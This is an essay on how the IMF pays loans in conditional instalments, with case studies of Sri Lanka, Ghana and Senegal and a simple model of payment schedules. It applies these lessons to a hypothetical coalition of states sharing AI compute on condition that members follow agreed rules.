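# Paying Out Benefits in Stages to Keep Leverage: IMF Loan Conditions as a Model for Sharing AI Compute

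## How the IMF pays out a loan in stages, and why

Staged release means paying out a benefit in parts and making each part depend on what the recipient has done since the last one. Providers do this because once they have handed over the whole benefit, they have nothing left to withhold if the recipient stops keeping its promises. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has lent to governments in stages for decades. It publishes most of the paperwork, so readers can follow a single payment from the first staff visit to the day the money becomes available.

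### Who borrows, and what the conditions are for

The IMF dates from 1944 and has about 190 member countries. Each member pays a subscription, called its quota, that is roughly based on the size of its economy. Quotas supply much of the money the IMF lends. A member's quota also largely determines its voting power and is the basis for how much it may borrow. An Executive Board of about two dozen directors, who represent the members, decides on loans. Staff economists negotiate with the borrower and write the reports, but they can't release payments.

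Governments turn to the Fund when they have a balance of payments problem, meaning that the country cannot find enough foreign currency to pay for its imports and service its foreign debts. In Sri Lanka, a recent and severe case, official reserves stood at $1.9 billion at the end of 2022, and the country left $2.8 billion of foreign debt payments unpaid that year, according to the IMF's *Sri Lanka Fifth and Sixth Reviews Under the Extended Arrangement* (2026). In March 2023 the Board approved a four-year loan of about $3 billion under the Extended Fund Facility, an instrument for payments problems that take years to fix. Staff put the country's financing gap for 2022 to 2027 at $25.7 billion. All Fund lending covers $3.3 billion of that gap, while debt relief and payments that Sri Lanka suspended cover about two thirds.

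Conditionality means making a benefit depend on agreed actions or results. The IMF gives two purposes for it. The first is to help a member solve its payments problem without measures that harm its own prosperity or that of other countries. For example, a government short of dollars could block imports, but that would shift part of the problem onto its trading partners. The second is to safeguard the IMF's money. The borrower's finances must become strong enough to repay the loan, so that the money is available to the next member in trouble.

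The two purposes mostly align, since a government that gets its deficit under control can also repay. Instalments serve both better than a single payment. If policy goes off course in the second year, the Fund has put only part of its money at risk, and the government still has a reason to correct course.

### The working vocabulary

The IMF calls the policies that a borrower agrees to carry out in return for a loan a program. The government describes the program in a letter of intent, usually with a longer, more detailed memorandum. The IMF then pays out the loan in instalments. Before each instalment after the first, the Board reviews the program and decides whether it is on track and whether to release the money.

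Conditions differ in how strictly they hold up payment. A prior action is a step that the government must take before the Board approves the loan or completes a review. A performance criterion is a measurable condition, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves or a ceiling on central bank lending to the government. If the government misses one, it doesn't receive the next instalment unless the Board grants a waiver, which is a decision to pay anyway because the Board judges that the program will still succeed. Most performance criteria apply on a test date, such as the end of June, but continuous ones, such as the ban on falling behind on foreign debts, apply every day.

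A structural benchmark is a reform commitment that often cannot be expressed as a number, such as a new procurement law or a new method for setting electricity prices. If a government misses a benchmark, the Board considers that in its overall judgment, but the government does not need a waiver. The same applies to indicative targets, which are numerical targets that staff track but that don't have the force of a performance criterion.

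Reforms carried more legal weight before 2009. That year, according to the IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024), the Fund discontinued performance criteria for structural measures and began to rely more on the judgment made at each review. Since then, the Fund has been able to make a payment without first granting a waiver for any single unfinished reform.

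A breached benchmark can't block a payment by itself, but the Fund can make fixing the breach a prior action, which can. It did this in the Sri Lankan review of May 2026. The government had let fuel and electricity prices fall below cost, which breached two benchmarks. It needed no waiver for either, but as prior actions, the electricity regulator had to issue a new tariff and the cabinet had to publish a decision to limit fuel subsidies and phase them out by the end of September.

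### Two senses of "tranche"

In its everyday sense, a "tranche" (French for slice) is one payment of a loan. Newspapers usually use the word this way, and so do many officials. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *IMF Executive Board Completes the Combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* (2026) calls the money released that May the sixth and seventh tranches of the loan.

The Fund uses "credit tranche" to mean a slice of borrowing measured against the member's quota, traditionally 25 percent of quota per slice. The term describes how much a country has borrowed, not when it receives the money. Borrowing beyond the first slice falls in the "upper credit tranches", for which the Fund expects stronger policies. Each payment to Sri Lanka, which a newspaper would call a "tranche", equals 43.9 percent of quota and so is larger than a whole credit tranche. The full loan comes to 395 percent of quota.

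The Fund formally calls each staged payment a "purchase" or a "disbursement", though "instalment" is less confusing. "Purchase" is meant literally, because the borrower uses its own currency to buy foreign currency or other reserve assets from the Fund, and repays the loan by buying its own currency back.

### Sri Lanka's seventh review, from start to finish

The Sri Lankan loan comes in nine equal instalments of SDR 254 million. The SDR, or special drawing right, is the Fund's unit of account. Its value comes from a weighted basket of five currencies (the US dollar, the euro, the Chinese renminbi, the yen and the pound sterling), so the dollar value of an instalment shifts with exchange rates. The two instalments the Board released together in May 2026 were worth about $695 million, or $347 million each. By December one instalment was worth about $340 million.

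The first instalment was paid when the Board approved the loan, so the seventh review released the eighth instalment. That instalment was due to become available from 1 October 2026, subject to a review based on end-of-June results and the continuous criteria. Staff visited in June, but on 30 June, the date for measuring those results, the IMF (2026) announced that the formal assessment would wait for a mission in the fall.

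That mission also left the two sides without agreement on the policies needed to conclude the review. On 23 September the IMF (2026) called the talks productive and said they would continue. The two sides reached a staff-level agreement in early October, as the Colombo newspaper Daily FT reported in *IMF reaches staff-level agreement; $ 345 m tranche hinges on 2027 Budget* (2026). A staff-level agreement settles the terms that IMF staff will recommend to the Board, but it releases no money. Here the Board's approval depended on the government's 2027 budget, which became the prior action for the review.

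The Board completed the review on 2 December 2026. According to the Fund's press release, as reported by the news agency IANS in *IMF board unlocks $340 million for Sri Lanka after seventh review* (2026), Sri Lanka could draw SDR 254 million at once, which brought the total to SDR 2.032 billion (about $2.7 billion). The Board also granted three waivers. One was for the end-June performance criterion on net international reserves, and two were for continuous criteria against falling behind on foreign payments and against imposing or tightening import restrictions to save foreign currency.

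The Fund rated the program's performance "broadly satisfactory" despite three waivers in one review. The details of at least two of the waivers make that rating easier to understand.

The government did not dispute that it had missed the reserves target. "It is a fact, so we admit that fact," the deputy finance minister, Anil Jayantha Fernando, said in remarks reported in Daily FT's *Govt. says IMF review shows economy stable* (2026). He mainly blamed the crisis in the Middle East and said the government expects to reach the target before the program ends. IMF staff had noted in their May report that the central bank slowed its dollar purchases after the war began, to avoid putting more pressure on the currency. They thought a slower build-up of reserves was warranted and proposed adjusting the end-June floor to allow for the shocks, but Sri Lanka still missed the target. Gross reserves,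 a broader measure than the one in the criterion, were $6.8 billion at the end of 2025 and $6.9 billion at the end of September 2026. In May, staff had projected $8.6 billion for the end of 2026.

The IMF had already reported in May that Sri Lanka was not meeting either of the two continuous criteria. The breach on foreign payments began in November 2025, when a cybercrime incident caused Sri Lanka to miss $2.5 million in payments to the government of Australia, or 0.002 percent of Sri Lanka's annual output. The criterion allows no new arrears, so a trivial sum breaches it just as a default would, and the number of waivers is a poor measure of how badly a program is going. The import restrictions are harder to dismiss, because discouraging countries from solving a currency shortage at their neighbors' expense is close to the first purpose the IMF gives for its conditions.

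The payment was also all or nothing. Sri Lanka had missed a main target, the one for reserves, and its structural reforms had slowed, as Xinhua noted in *IMF approves 340 mln USD disbursement to Sri Lanka* (2026). It still received the full SDR 254 million, about two months after the scheduled date.

The Fund held out for the budget, and the government delivered it, though the terms seem to have softened. In May, Kenji Okamura, the Fund's deputy managing director, welcomed a commitment to comply with the ceiling on primary expenditure (spending before interest) from 2027 onward. In December he called the 2027 fiscal expansion appropriate, because it made room for rebuilding after a cyclone, and spoke of keeping any deviation from the ceiling temporary. It's hard to tell how much the pending $340 million influenced the final budget, since the government defaulted in 2022 and has its own reasons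 to be careful.

### What is left to withhold

Leverage here means the value to the recipient of what the provider can still withhold, minus the value of the recipient's best alternative. Sri Lanka's loan shows how it declines. Just after approval in March 2023, the Fund had paid SDR 254 million and still held SDR 2.032 billion. After the seventh review, it had paid SDR 2.032 billion and still held SDR 254 million. The last instalment becomes available on 1 March 2027 if the Board completes the eighth review. From then on, the Fund will have nothing left to withhold under this loan, though staff project that repayments will continue until 2037.

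Sri Lanka's other options for borrowing are also improving. IMF staff expect the government to sell $1.5 billion of bonds in 2027, more than four times the value of the last instalment. If it does, the Fund will have lost leverage both because it has less money left to withhold and because Sri Lanka needs that money less. This would be partly a result of the program's success, since a country that has repaired its finances can borrow elsewhere. The Fund keeps some influence because a government that may need another loan has reason to stay on good terms. But a payment schedule can't guarantee that influence, which depends on how likely the government thinks another crisis is.

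The Fund can tolerate this because the loan was meant to end. The policies in a program are also supposed to fix the borrower's own economy, so a government has some reason to continue them when the money stops.

### The same problem with AI compute

Now suppose that countries receive computing power instead of loans. Compute means the processing power of specialized AI chips, whether a country owns the chips or rents time on them in someone else's data center. A coalition here is a group of states that shares the benefits of AI among members who accept common rules. The rules might cover how members test powerful AI systems or who they may pass chips on to.

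Two years after the coalition admits a new member and gives it compute, it still wants the member to follow the rules. If all the chips arrived in the first few months, the member already has most of what it joined for, and the coalition is like a lender that has paid out the whole loan. In some ways it is worse off than the Fund, because compute given as a benefit of membership creates no debt to repay, and the rules may mainly protect other countries while burdening the member every year. Even a member that signed in good faith could find, once the chips are running, that it has little reason to keep following the rules.

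Could the coalition release compute the way the IMF releases loans, in stages with a review before each, so that in the second year, or the fifth, it still holds compute the member wants?

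## Setting the size and timing of each instalment

The schedule a provider agrees to at the start largely determines how much it can still withhold in later years. The IMF has had written rules for these schedules since 1985. The current version, Decision No. 7925, is about a page long and appears in the IMF's *Relationship Between Performance Criteria and Phasing of Purchases Under Fund Arrangements*. It covers how to spread payments out. A short calculation can partly answer the separate question of how large a later payment must be to keep a borrower meeting its conditions.

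### The Fund's rules on phasing

Phasing is the schedule that sets the size and date of each instalment. Under the decision, a loan has at least two purchases in every 12 months besides the initial one, each with its own performance criteria. Purchase dates and test dates should be spread as evenly as possible over the life of the loan. Sri Lanka's nine equal instalments over four years match the minimum exactly, with one at approval and then two a year.

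Reviews normally come every six months. The IMF's 2024 guidance lets staff move to quarterly reviews if a country is especially vulnerable, the outlook is very uncertain, or the government has a poor record of carrying out its program. With quarterly payments, the last test date has to fall within the final three months of the loan, so the government has targets to meet almost until the end.

The Board approves the dates and amounts for the whole loan at the start, but it doesn't set all the targets then. Performance criteria should normally cover at least the first six months of purchases. For the rest of the year, staff can use indicative targets, since they often can't forecast an economy in crisis much further ahead. Later reviews set the remaining targets and can change the amounts. Governments should report the data for each test within two months.

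The rules also allow front-loading, or paying a larger share of the total in the early instalments. Staff can justify it by the timing of the country's need, the order in which other lenders will pay, or low reserves, among other grounds. The guidance links early payments to early reforms, because a government's completed reforms help protect the Fund's money.

Ghana's loan was mildly front-loaded. It totalled SDR 2.24 billion (about $3 billion) in seven instalments, the last of them SDR 265.9 million, according to the IMF's *Ghana 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). The IMF paid SDR 267.5 million after the fourth review in July 2025 (IMF, 2025) and the same amount after the fifth in December (IMF, 2025). The first four instalments therefore averaged SDR 360 million, about a third more than the average for the last three.

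When investors are pulling their money out of a country, only a large early payment may help, but reforms to banks or companies take years to show results. By then private lenders may have returned, and the country may no longer need the later instalments. The Fund has heavily front-loaded its loans in such cases, including Argentina's, which gives up leverage.

### Paying when the work is done

An alternative to fixed dates is the floating tranche, an instalment that a borrower receives once it completes a particular reform. IMF staff weighed the idea in *The Modalities of Conditionality* (2002).

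The main argument for it was political. A government is more likely to treat a reform as its own if it can choose when to take it through parliament, and no one has to set a date for events that are hard to predict, such as a state company finding a buyer. There were also precedents. Since 1999, heavily indebted poor countries had received their full debt relief when they met a set of conditions, rather than after a fixed three-year wait.

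The World Bank had also tried floating tranches in Africa from 1995, in nine of the 21 loans that an evaluation covered. Borrowers under that initiative did better than comparable countries, but this is weak evidence for floating tranches. The Bank had also picked governments that it expected to be more committed than average and cut the number of conditions to 21 per loan, from an earlier regional average of 38, and either of these could explain the result.

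The case against floating tranches rests on timing. A tax increase that would close the deficit if it started in January may be too small if it starts in December. Some reforms also have to come in order. For example, a country may need a bankruptcy law before its companies can restructure their debts. The Fund was also trying to limit its conditions to reforms that a program couldn't do without, which tend to be urgent. Floating tranches work best for reforms that can wait, and those were largely the ones that staff planned to stop requiring.

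IMF staff suggested that the Fund could split some loans into a fixed part and a floating part. The fixed part would follow the usual schedule and would have to work as a program on its own. The floating part would reward reforms that take longer, and the borrower could draw it only while the fixed part stayed on track. Staff expected few programs to need this split.

In practice, many instalments float even when they aren't designed to. By the staff's count, the Fund had completed about two thirds of all reviews more than a month late, and over a third more than four months late. Sri Lanka's eighth instalment was delayed two months pending a budget, which made it close to a floating tranche.

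A compute coalition would probably find it useful to distinguish tasks from duties. A new member could earn a shipment by passing an export control law, whenever its parliament manages to do so. But a duty such as keeping chips out of other countries' hands has no completion date that could trigger a floating tranche, so the coalition needs to set fixed dates for instalments tied to duties of that kind.

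### Dividing a bargain into small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling described the theory behind staged payment in 1956, before the Fund's rules existed. He imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the other keeping its money, so neither pays. If they split the sum into many small gifts and take turns, each risks only one small gift at a time. Each also has a reason to continue, because cheating would end an exchange that both want.

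Schelling thought that small steps also make threats easier to believe. If a donor can only end all of its aid or none of it, the recipient may doubt that the donor will take a step so painful to both. But a donor might actually cut a little aid for each small misuse.

His example of how this can go wrong was from 1950, when the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced larger allotments for European countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. It hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had gained or lost. The Fund's schedules avoid that problem because everyone can see when SDR 254 million fails to arrive on the published date.

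Later economists worked out when gradual exchange can succeed without a court to enforce it. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, studied a seller who has to invest before the buyer pays. If the seller invests everything at once, the buyer can keep the benefit and pay nothing, so a seller who foresees this never invests. Their solution is for the seller to invest in steadily smaller steps, with the buyer paying for each one so as not to lose the next. Intuitively, the steps shrink because the buyer pays to secure what is still to come, and less remains as the project nears completion.

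Exchanging something piece by piece works only if neither side knows which piece will be the last. If they do know, the buyer won't pay for that piece and the seller won't supply it. The piece before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier piece, so the exchange never begins. The IMF avoids this because it has committed to a schedule and intends to pay the final instalment to a borrower that has complied until then. It still has to worry about what the borrower does after that payment.

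### A test for a payment schedule

Suppose a member receives a benefit worth *b* at each stage and loses *c* by complying with the rules. It could break the deal at any date for a one-time gain *G*, but the provider would then send nothing more. The member values anything one stage away at only a fraction *d* of what it would be worth now.

Today the member can break the deal and take *G*. Or it can comply for one more stage, collect *b*, pay *c*, and break the deal then. It waits if

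*d*(*b* − *c* + *G*) ≥ *G*

which is the same as

*b* − *c* ≥ *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

The left side is what the member nets from one more stage, and the right side is what it loses by delaying the gain for that long.

If the total benefit is 800 over eight stages, with *c* = 30, *G* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.95, the threshold is 1,000 × 0.05/0.95, or 52.6. With six-month stages, this value of *d* means a discount rate of about 11 percent a year. Eight equal instalments of 100 leave the member 70 per stage after costs, so it stays. If the provider pays 400 first, the other seven instalments are about 57 each, which leaves only 27 per stage after costs, so the member takes the 400 and breaks the deal at once.

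| How the provider divides 800 | Each later instalment | Less the cost of 30 | What the member does (threshold 52.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal instalments | 100 | 70 | Stays until the last instalment |
| 200 first, then seven equal | 85.7 | 55.7 | Stays until the last instalment |
| 400 first, then seven equal | 57.1 | 27.1 | Breaks after the first instalment |
| Ten equal instalments | 80 | 50 | Breaks after the first instalment |

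The provider has some room to front-load. With eight instalments, it can make the first as large as 221 before the rest become too small to keep the member complying. It has less room to spread the money over more instalments. Each one must clear the threshold by itself, so the provider can use at most nine equal instalments.

The arithmetic also partly supports the Fund's practice of tying early money to early reform. Suppose the member does all the costly work before the first payment, so that complying afterwards costs it nothing. The later instalments of 57 are then enough, since they exceed the threshold of 52.6. This helps only if the work is hard to undo and the rules impose no running costs, as might be true of a pension reform. Many of the rules a compute coalition would want, such as regular testing of powerful systems, cost something every year.

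More frequent reviews change the result only slightly. Suppose the provider halves every stage and sends sixteen instalments of 50 over the same period, and the member gives up 15 to comply each time. The threshold falls to about 26 and the member nets 35, so the member's margin is much the same as before. With quarterly reviews, however, the provider has less at risk at any moment and learns of trouble sooner.

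Instalments worth 800 in total can hold off a temptation worth 1,000 because the member is only postponing the 1,000, not giving it up, and it loses about 50 by waiting one stage.

### What the test leaves out

That result holds only if the gain will still be available next time. If the member has only one chance to break the deal, it will do so, because the gain of 1,000 exceeds what it would net from the seven remaining instalments, worth about 401 today.

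Besides impatience, *d* reflects whether a government expects to stay in power, since one that expects to lose the next election may care little about instalments its successor will receive. With *d* at 0.90, the threshold more than doubles to 111, so even equal instalments of 100 fall short.

*G* can also grow over time, because a country with many chips can do more outside the rules than one with few. Suppose the gain from breaking the deal starts at 1,000 and grows by 60 with each shipment. A member that nets nothing from the next stage will still wait, because 0.95 × 1,060 is 1,007, which is more than it would gain by breaking the deal now. It is complying only so that it can break the deal later with more chips. Good behavior in the early stages is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, since a reviewer would find it hard to tell this member from a loyal one.

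The test also assumes that the provider notices a breach immediately. If the provider notices only after sending one more instalment, the member will leave a stage earlier. After the seventh instalment, the member can break the deal and still collect the eighth, which is worth 1,095 today, while complying is worth 1,016.5. The Fund's two-month limit on reporting delays partly guards against this.

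Two other simplifications make the provider's position look stronger than it is. The value *b* should count only what the member can't get elsewhere, so a rival supplier can push a schedule below the threshold even if the provider changes nothing. Real members can also cheat a little at a time. Schelling pointed out that if the only punishment available is a large one, the other side can take a series of steps that are each too small to trigger it.

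The numbers are illustrative, and a real coalition would know its own *b* far better than a member's *G*. The test is more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting what any government will do.

### After the last instalment

The member with eight equal instalments has complied throughout, but once it has the eighth, *b* is zero. Breaking the deal now is worth 1,000, while complying for another stage and then breaking it is worth 0.95 × (1,000 − 30), or 921.5, so the member breaks it now. Staging has delayed the breach by seven stages, or three and a half years if each lasts six months.

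A different schedule can't fix this. A larger final instalment gives the member a stronger reason to reach the end, but leaves it in the same position afterwards. To keep the member complying, something else worth at least 82.6 per stage (the threshold plus the cost of complying) has to replace the instalment. The Fund has several partial substitutes, and Ghana is now an example of most of them. The Board released Ghana's final instalment of SDR 265.9 million on 27 July 2026.

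The most obvious substitute is Ghana's debt to the Fund, but the debt mainly helps the Fund get its money back. It equals 3.2 percent of Ghana's annual output in 2026, and Fund staff project that repayments will rise from about $290 million in 2027 to $540 million in 2031. A government that owes money has to stay in contact with its lender. But Ghana could make every payment on time while abandoning the program's policies, and the Fund could do little about it.

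When a former borrower still owes a large amount, the Fund can also carry out a post-financing assessment, in which staff examine whether the country will be able to repay. A bad assessment may worry investors, but the Board has no payment to withhold.

A government may also stick to its program because it wants to be able to borrow again. Under the 2024 guidance, a stronger record of carrying out policies generally supports a larger loan, so a government that drops its program may get a smaller one in the next crisis. But in mid-2026 another crisis must have seemed fairly remote to Ghana's government. Gross reserves had nearly doubled in 2025 to $11.9 billion, gold prices were historically high, and IMF staff saw no need for Fund money after the loan ended.

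Ghana asked for a successor program, a 36-month Policy Coordination Instrument, under which the Fund sets targets and reviews them every six months but lends nothing. The reward is the Fund's endorsement, which Ghana hopes will encourage donors and help the government return to international bond markets. Fund staff expect it to borrow there again from 2028. The World Bank plans two budget support operations of $300 million each, in 2027 and 2029. Fund staff also hope the instrument will discourage overspending around the 2028 election, since it runs past the vote.

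The order of events gave the Fund no extra leverage. A country can't have this instrument and Ghana's type of loan at the same time, so the Board could approve the new program only after Ghana had received the last of the money. The Fund did use the final review to make Ghana complete three prior actions, on tax administration, the central bank's gold purchases and two weak banks. But when the commitments for the next three years took effect, the Fund had no loan money left to pay out.

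They are also looser in one important respect. The new target for the 2027 primary surplus (the budget balance before interest) is 0.5 percent of output, whereas staff had projected 1.5 percent at the fifth review. This may be partly because the lender has run out of instalments. Another possible reason is that Ghana needs to save less, since its public debt fell from 70 percent of output in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025. Staff still expect the country to reach its debt goal of 45 percent by 2034.

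The early results are good. In November 2026 IMF staff and the government agreed on the first review, according to Graphic Online's *IMF praises Ghana’s growth and fiscal position after first PCI review*. Ghana had met most of its numerical targets, and parliament had passed a new law on the state cocoa board. Reserves had been falling for some months, so the government had moved foreign exchange dealing out of the central bank and required large mines to sell it more of their gold.

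This is only one review, though, about three months after the last payment, in a year of strong growth and low inflation. Here *c* is low and *G* probably is too. The election year will be more informative, because a government that wants votes has a reason to spend and cares less about the value of the Fund's endorsement after the election.

A coalition could at least avoid the Fund's awkward sequence by making the last shipment under one agreement depend on the member signing the next, which would also provide compute. Chips age and need replacing, so the shipments might never have to end.

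## Writing conditions that can be checked

An instalment gives a provider leverage only if the provider can find out, before releasing it, whether the recipient did what it promised. That depends on how the two sides worded the promise and who supplies the evidence.

### Choosing what to require

Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* (2002), a condition must concern something reasonably within the government's control, directly or indirectly, such as public spending but not export prices. The condition must also be critical to the program's goals or to monitoring progress, unless the Fund needs it to uphold its founding treaty. A step counts as critical only if staff expect the program to miss its goals without it, so a reform doesn't qualify just because it would benefit the country.

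The guidelines also limit conditions to the minimum necessary. Every condition takes officials' time, and programs with many conditions tend to break down more often. Staff need a fuller justification for conditions outside the Fund's main areas, which are budgets, money, exchange rates and the financial system.

The Fund hasn't applied the criticality test as strictly as it is worded. The Board often completes reviews with a condition unmet, which it could rarely do if every condition were essential. IMF staff acknowledged in *Conditionality in Fund-Supported Programs* (2009) that this practice makes some conditions look dispensable.

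### Matching the condition to the commitment

A floor on foreign reserves works well as a performance criterion because the central bank can count its reserves on a fixed date. But the total also depends on whether other lenders pay on time. Many programs therefore include an adjuster, a formula that changes the target automatically when something outside the government's control goes wrong. The IMF staff paper *The Modalities of Conditionality* gives sample wording that lowers the floor by the full shortfall in foreign financing, up to $100 million.

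Suppose the floor is $3 billion and the government expects $400 million from other lenders by the end of June, but only $250 million arrives. The shortfall is $150 million, but the floor can fall by at most $100 million, to $2.9 billion, so the government has to find the other $50 million itself. Adjusters can also make a weak program look strong. Donors tend to pay less than the Fund projects, so staff and the government can announce a demanding floor that the adjuster will probably lower.

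A ban works better as a continuous criterion. If the Fund checked only twice a year whether a government was restricting access to foreign currency, the government could lift the restrictions for the test date and bring them back the next day. But a continuous ban usually makes no allowance for trivial breaches, such as Sri Lanka's small missed payment to Australia.

A new law is harder to write a condition for, because the government controls when it sends a bill to parliament but not always whether parliament passes it or with what amendments. Since 2009 the Fund has used structural benchmarks for such commitments, typically with a target date. If the Fund doubts that the law will pass, it can make approval by the cabinet or parliament a prior action, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice* on its review of the guidelines.

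Prior actions work best for steps that a government can finish before the Board meets. Yemen's cabinet had to approve amendments to the banking law, and Bulgaria had to appoint a director for its deposit insurance fund. Anyone can confirm that Bulgaria made the appointment, but that doesn't show how well the director will do the job.

### Paying for actions or for results

If a government collects too little tax, the Fund could set a condition on an action, such as opening an office for large taxpayers. It could instead set a condition on an outcome, such as a revenue target, and let the government work out how to reach it.

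When a loan condition specifies an outcome, the government can choose its own methods and change them if they don't work. IMF staff don't have to predict correctly which reforms will raise revenue. But the government can reach the target in harmful ways. It might delay tax refunds it owes to businesses, or offer an amnesty that brings in money now but encourages people to pay late in future. The IMF could try to list every unacceptable method, but its staff thought this might be more intrusive than agreeing on the right actions.

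Conditions on actions have the opposite weakness, since they reward a government for following the plan even if the plan was wrong.

The choice of condition also determines who bears the risk of bad luck. If a drought cuts tax revenue, a government with a revenue target may lose its instalment when it needs the money most. If the condition was to open the office, the Fund pays anyway and bears more of the risk that the program falls short. Economic theory suggests sharing this risk when the lender can't fully observe what the borrower does, because a government that loses something when revenue falls has a reason to work harder at the parts staff can't see. The best contract therefore generally depends on both actions and results.

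Evidence on outcomes also arrives later. Staff can read a law on the day it is published, but they may need years to learn whether it changed anything, and by then the Fund may have paid out the whole loan. In a draft of the guidelines, the IMF (2002) limited outcome conditions to results that a government can reasonably control and that staff can verify in time. Outcome conditions are therefore better suited to slow reforms in long programs, where reviews continue for several years.

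The distinction between actions and outcomes also blurs when the Board decides whether to excuse a missed condition. If it excuses a missed revenue target because the government followed sensible policies, it is in effect paying for actions. And it is more likely to excuse a missed action if the revenue came in anyway.

A compute coalition would probably need conditions on both actions and outcomes. A member can pass a strict export control law and never enforce it. But a condition that no chips leave the country would penalize a government even for smuggling it had tried to stop, and only after someone found the chips. The coalition could require the law and a set number of inspections, and treat smuggling as an outcome that the member has to explain at the next review.

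### Do prior actions reveal commitment?

The Fund came to rely much more on prior actions during the 1990s. Programs averaged fewer than 0.5 a year in 1987–90 and more than five in 1997–99. A minority of countries accounted for much of the increase. The median rose only to 1.5, while Ukraine's 1997 program had 45.

One reason the IMF asked for so many prior actions was to test whether a government was serious. This works only if the actions are demanding enough that a government planning to abandon the program would rather go without the loan. Many don't look that demanding. A government can appoint a director or adopt an action plan, collect its first instalment and then do very little.

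In programs from 1992 to 1999, the IMF asked for more up front from borrowers it had reason to doubt. In a study of these programs, IMF staff scored how well each government had carried out structural reforms under its previous program, with 0 for a condition never met, 1 for one met late and 2 for one met on time. For stand-by loans, the IMF's standard short-term type, a government whose average score was one point lower faced about seven more prior actions in its next program. A change of government added about two.

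But the number of prior actions had no significant effect on whether the program later stopped, and governments with more prior actions did not carry out their other reforms any better. Both comparisons accounted for how the government had performed under its previous program.

Staff called these results preliminary, and the results may understate the benefit of prior actions. Negotiators probably ask for more prior actions from governments they distrust, for reasons that a score based on past reforms doesn't measure. If those governments would otherwise have done worse than average, prior actions could have helped them without any visible effect in the results. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that a long list of prior actions can separate reliable borrowers from unreliable ones.

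What a prior action does secure is the step itself. That may be enough if the step is valuable and hard to reverse.

### Why the Fund softened its conditions on reforms

Before 2009, the Fund's performance criteria could include structural reforms, such as a new law or a privatization. In stand-by loans from 1995 to 2007, governments missed 37 percent of structural performance criteria, compared with 13 percent of quantitative ones.

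Part of the problem was that a performance criterion has to be precise enough for staff to check objectively, and it is hard to describe a reform that precisely without losing its substance. "Submit a bankruptcy bill by 30 June" is easy to check, but a government can meet it with a bad bill.

In January 2009 IMF staff proposed abolishing all performance criteria, including those for reserves and deficits. Programs would still have had dated targets and payments in instalments, but a missed target would no longer have stopped a payment by itself. The Board would have decided at each review whether something else, such as corrective action by the government, made up for the miss. A borrower that had met every target and kept its policies on course could have expected the Board to complete the review.

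IMF staff argued that the Fund already largely did this, since 78 percent of instalments in stand-by loans depended on a review as well as on performance criteria. Requests for waivers embarrassed governments and worried investors even when the Board was satisfied with the program. Some governments also rearranged their accounts to technically meet a criterion.

The Board accepted only part of this. In March 2009 it kept the quantitative criteria and dropped the structural ones, and the change took effect on 1 May.

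The reform made it easier to judge the substance of a measure. If parliament passes a law three weeks late, or in a different but equally effective form, staff can use the review to assess whether the law achieves its purpose.

The Fund gave up a clear signal to stop paying. Staff had warned that without performance criteria they might find it harder to declare a program off track, and that people would worry more about political interference in the Board's decisions. When a country misses a performance criterion, the Board has to explain why it is paying anyway, whereas when a country misses a benchmark, a director who wants to hold back the money has to argue that the reform matters enough to justify it.

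The loss was probably smaller than the change in the rules suggests, because governments were missing more than a third of the hard conditions and programs often continued anyway. The Fund can also turn a missed reform into a prior action, as it did with Sri Lanka's electricity prices. That restores the pressure, but only after the government has missed the reform.

### When the figures are late or false

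The Fund measures most of its conditions with figures that the borrower supplies. Its two-month limit on reporting delays keeps those figures reasonably current, but a borrower still typically can't draw money for four to eight weeks after each test date while the data come in. If the data still aren't available, the Board can grant a waiver of applicability, which lets the Fund pay without knowing whether the borrower met the criterion. The Board may do so only if it expects the program to succeed and sees no clear evidence that the borrower missed the criterion.

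A time limit does little about false figures. The guidelines therefore let the Fund set conditions on the accuracy of data and on the central bank's internal controls. Under its misreporting policy, if the Fund pays an instalment because it wrongly believed that the borrower had met a performance criterion, it treats the payment as "noncomplying" and expects the country to repay it early, though the Board can waive early repayment. The policy also covers false reports about prior actions.

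Early repayment is an awkward penalty because a country in a Fund program is usually short of foreign currency, so demanding the money back could cause the kind of crisis the loan was supposed to prevent. The Fund can more easily threaten to stop paying and refuse a new loan until the government corrects its figures and fixes whatever allowed the misreporting.

### Senegal's hidden debt

The Fund has been using that threat in Senegal since 2024. It had approved the country's most recent program in June 2023, when central government debt was officially well under 80 percent of annual output. The opposition won power in 2024, and that September the new leaders said their predecessors had hidden debt.

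The evidence came from Senegal's own finance inspectorate, which had examined public accounts from 2019 to March 2024. The IMF (2024) reported in October that the government had spent much more on investment than its accounts showed, and had paid for it with foreign loans and borrowing from domestic banks. In February 2025 the Court of Auditors confirmed that the old figures were wrong. According to the IMF (2025), deficits from 2019 to 2023 were larger than reported by an average of 5.6 percent of output a year. That adds up to about 28 percent of output over five years, which roughly matches the hidden loans the audit identified, equal to 25.3 percent of output.

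In August of that year, the IMF (2025) reported that Forvis Mazars, an international audit firm, had reconciled the debt records and found more debt. In November, the IMF (2025) published a higher, broader estimate that covered the whole public sector and included unpaid domestic bills.

| Estimate | Debt at end of 2023 (% of output) | Debt at end of 2024 (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Original official figure, central government | 74.4 | – |
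| After the Court of Auditors' report, central government | 99.7 | 105.7 |
| After the Forvis Mazars work, central government | 111.0 | 118.8 |
| November 2025, whole public sector | – | 132 |

The Fund puts Senegal's undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion, and some analysts put it closer to $13 billion, according to Reuters' *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026). The frozen program was worth $1.8 billion. Senegal still has to deal with the debt, but while the borrowing stayed hidden, the old government could have both the extra loans and the Fund's instalments. Paying in stages gives a government no reason to stop a breach that it expects to keep secret.

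After the freeze, Senegal had to rely more on expensive short-term foreign loans. The Fund asked it to consolidate debt management under one ministry, build a single debt database, audit its unpaid bills and tighten controls on spending commitments. Senegal formally requested a new program in autumn 2025, but a Fund mission that ended in November produced no agreement. The mission chief said staff were preparing the misreporting waiver alongside the new program, although the Board might not consider them together (Africanews, *IMF mission to Senegal ends without new lending programme*, 2025).

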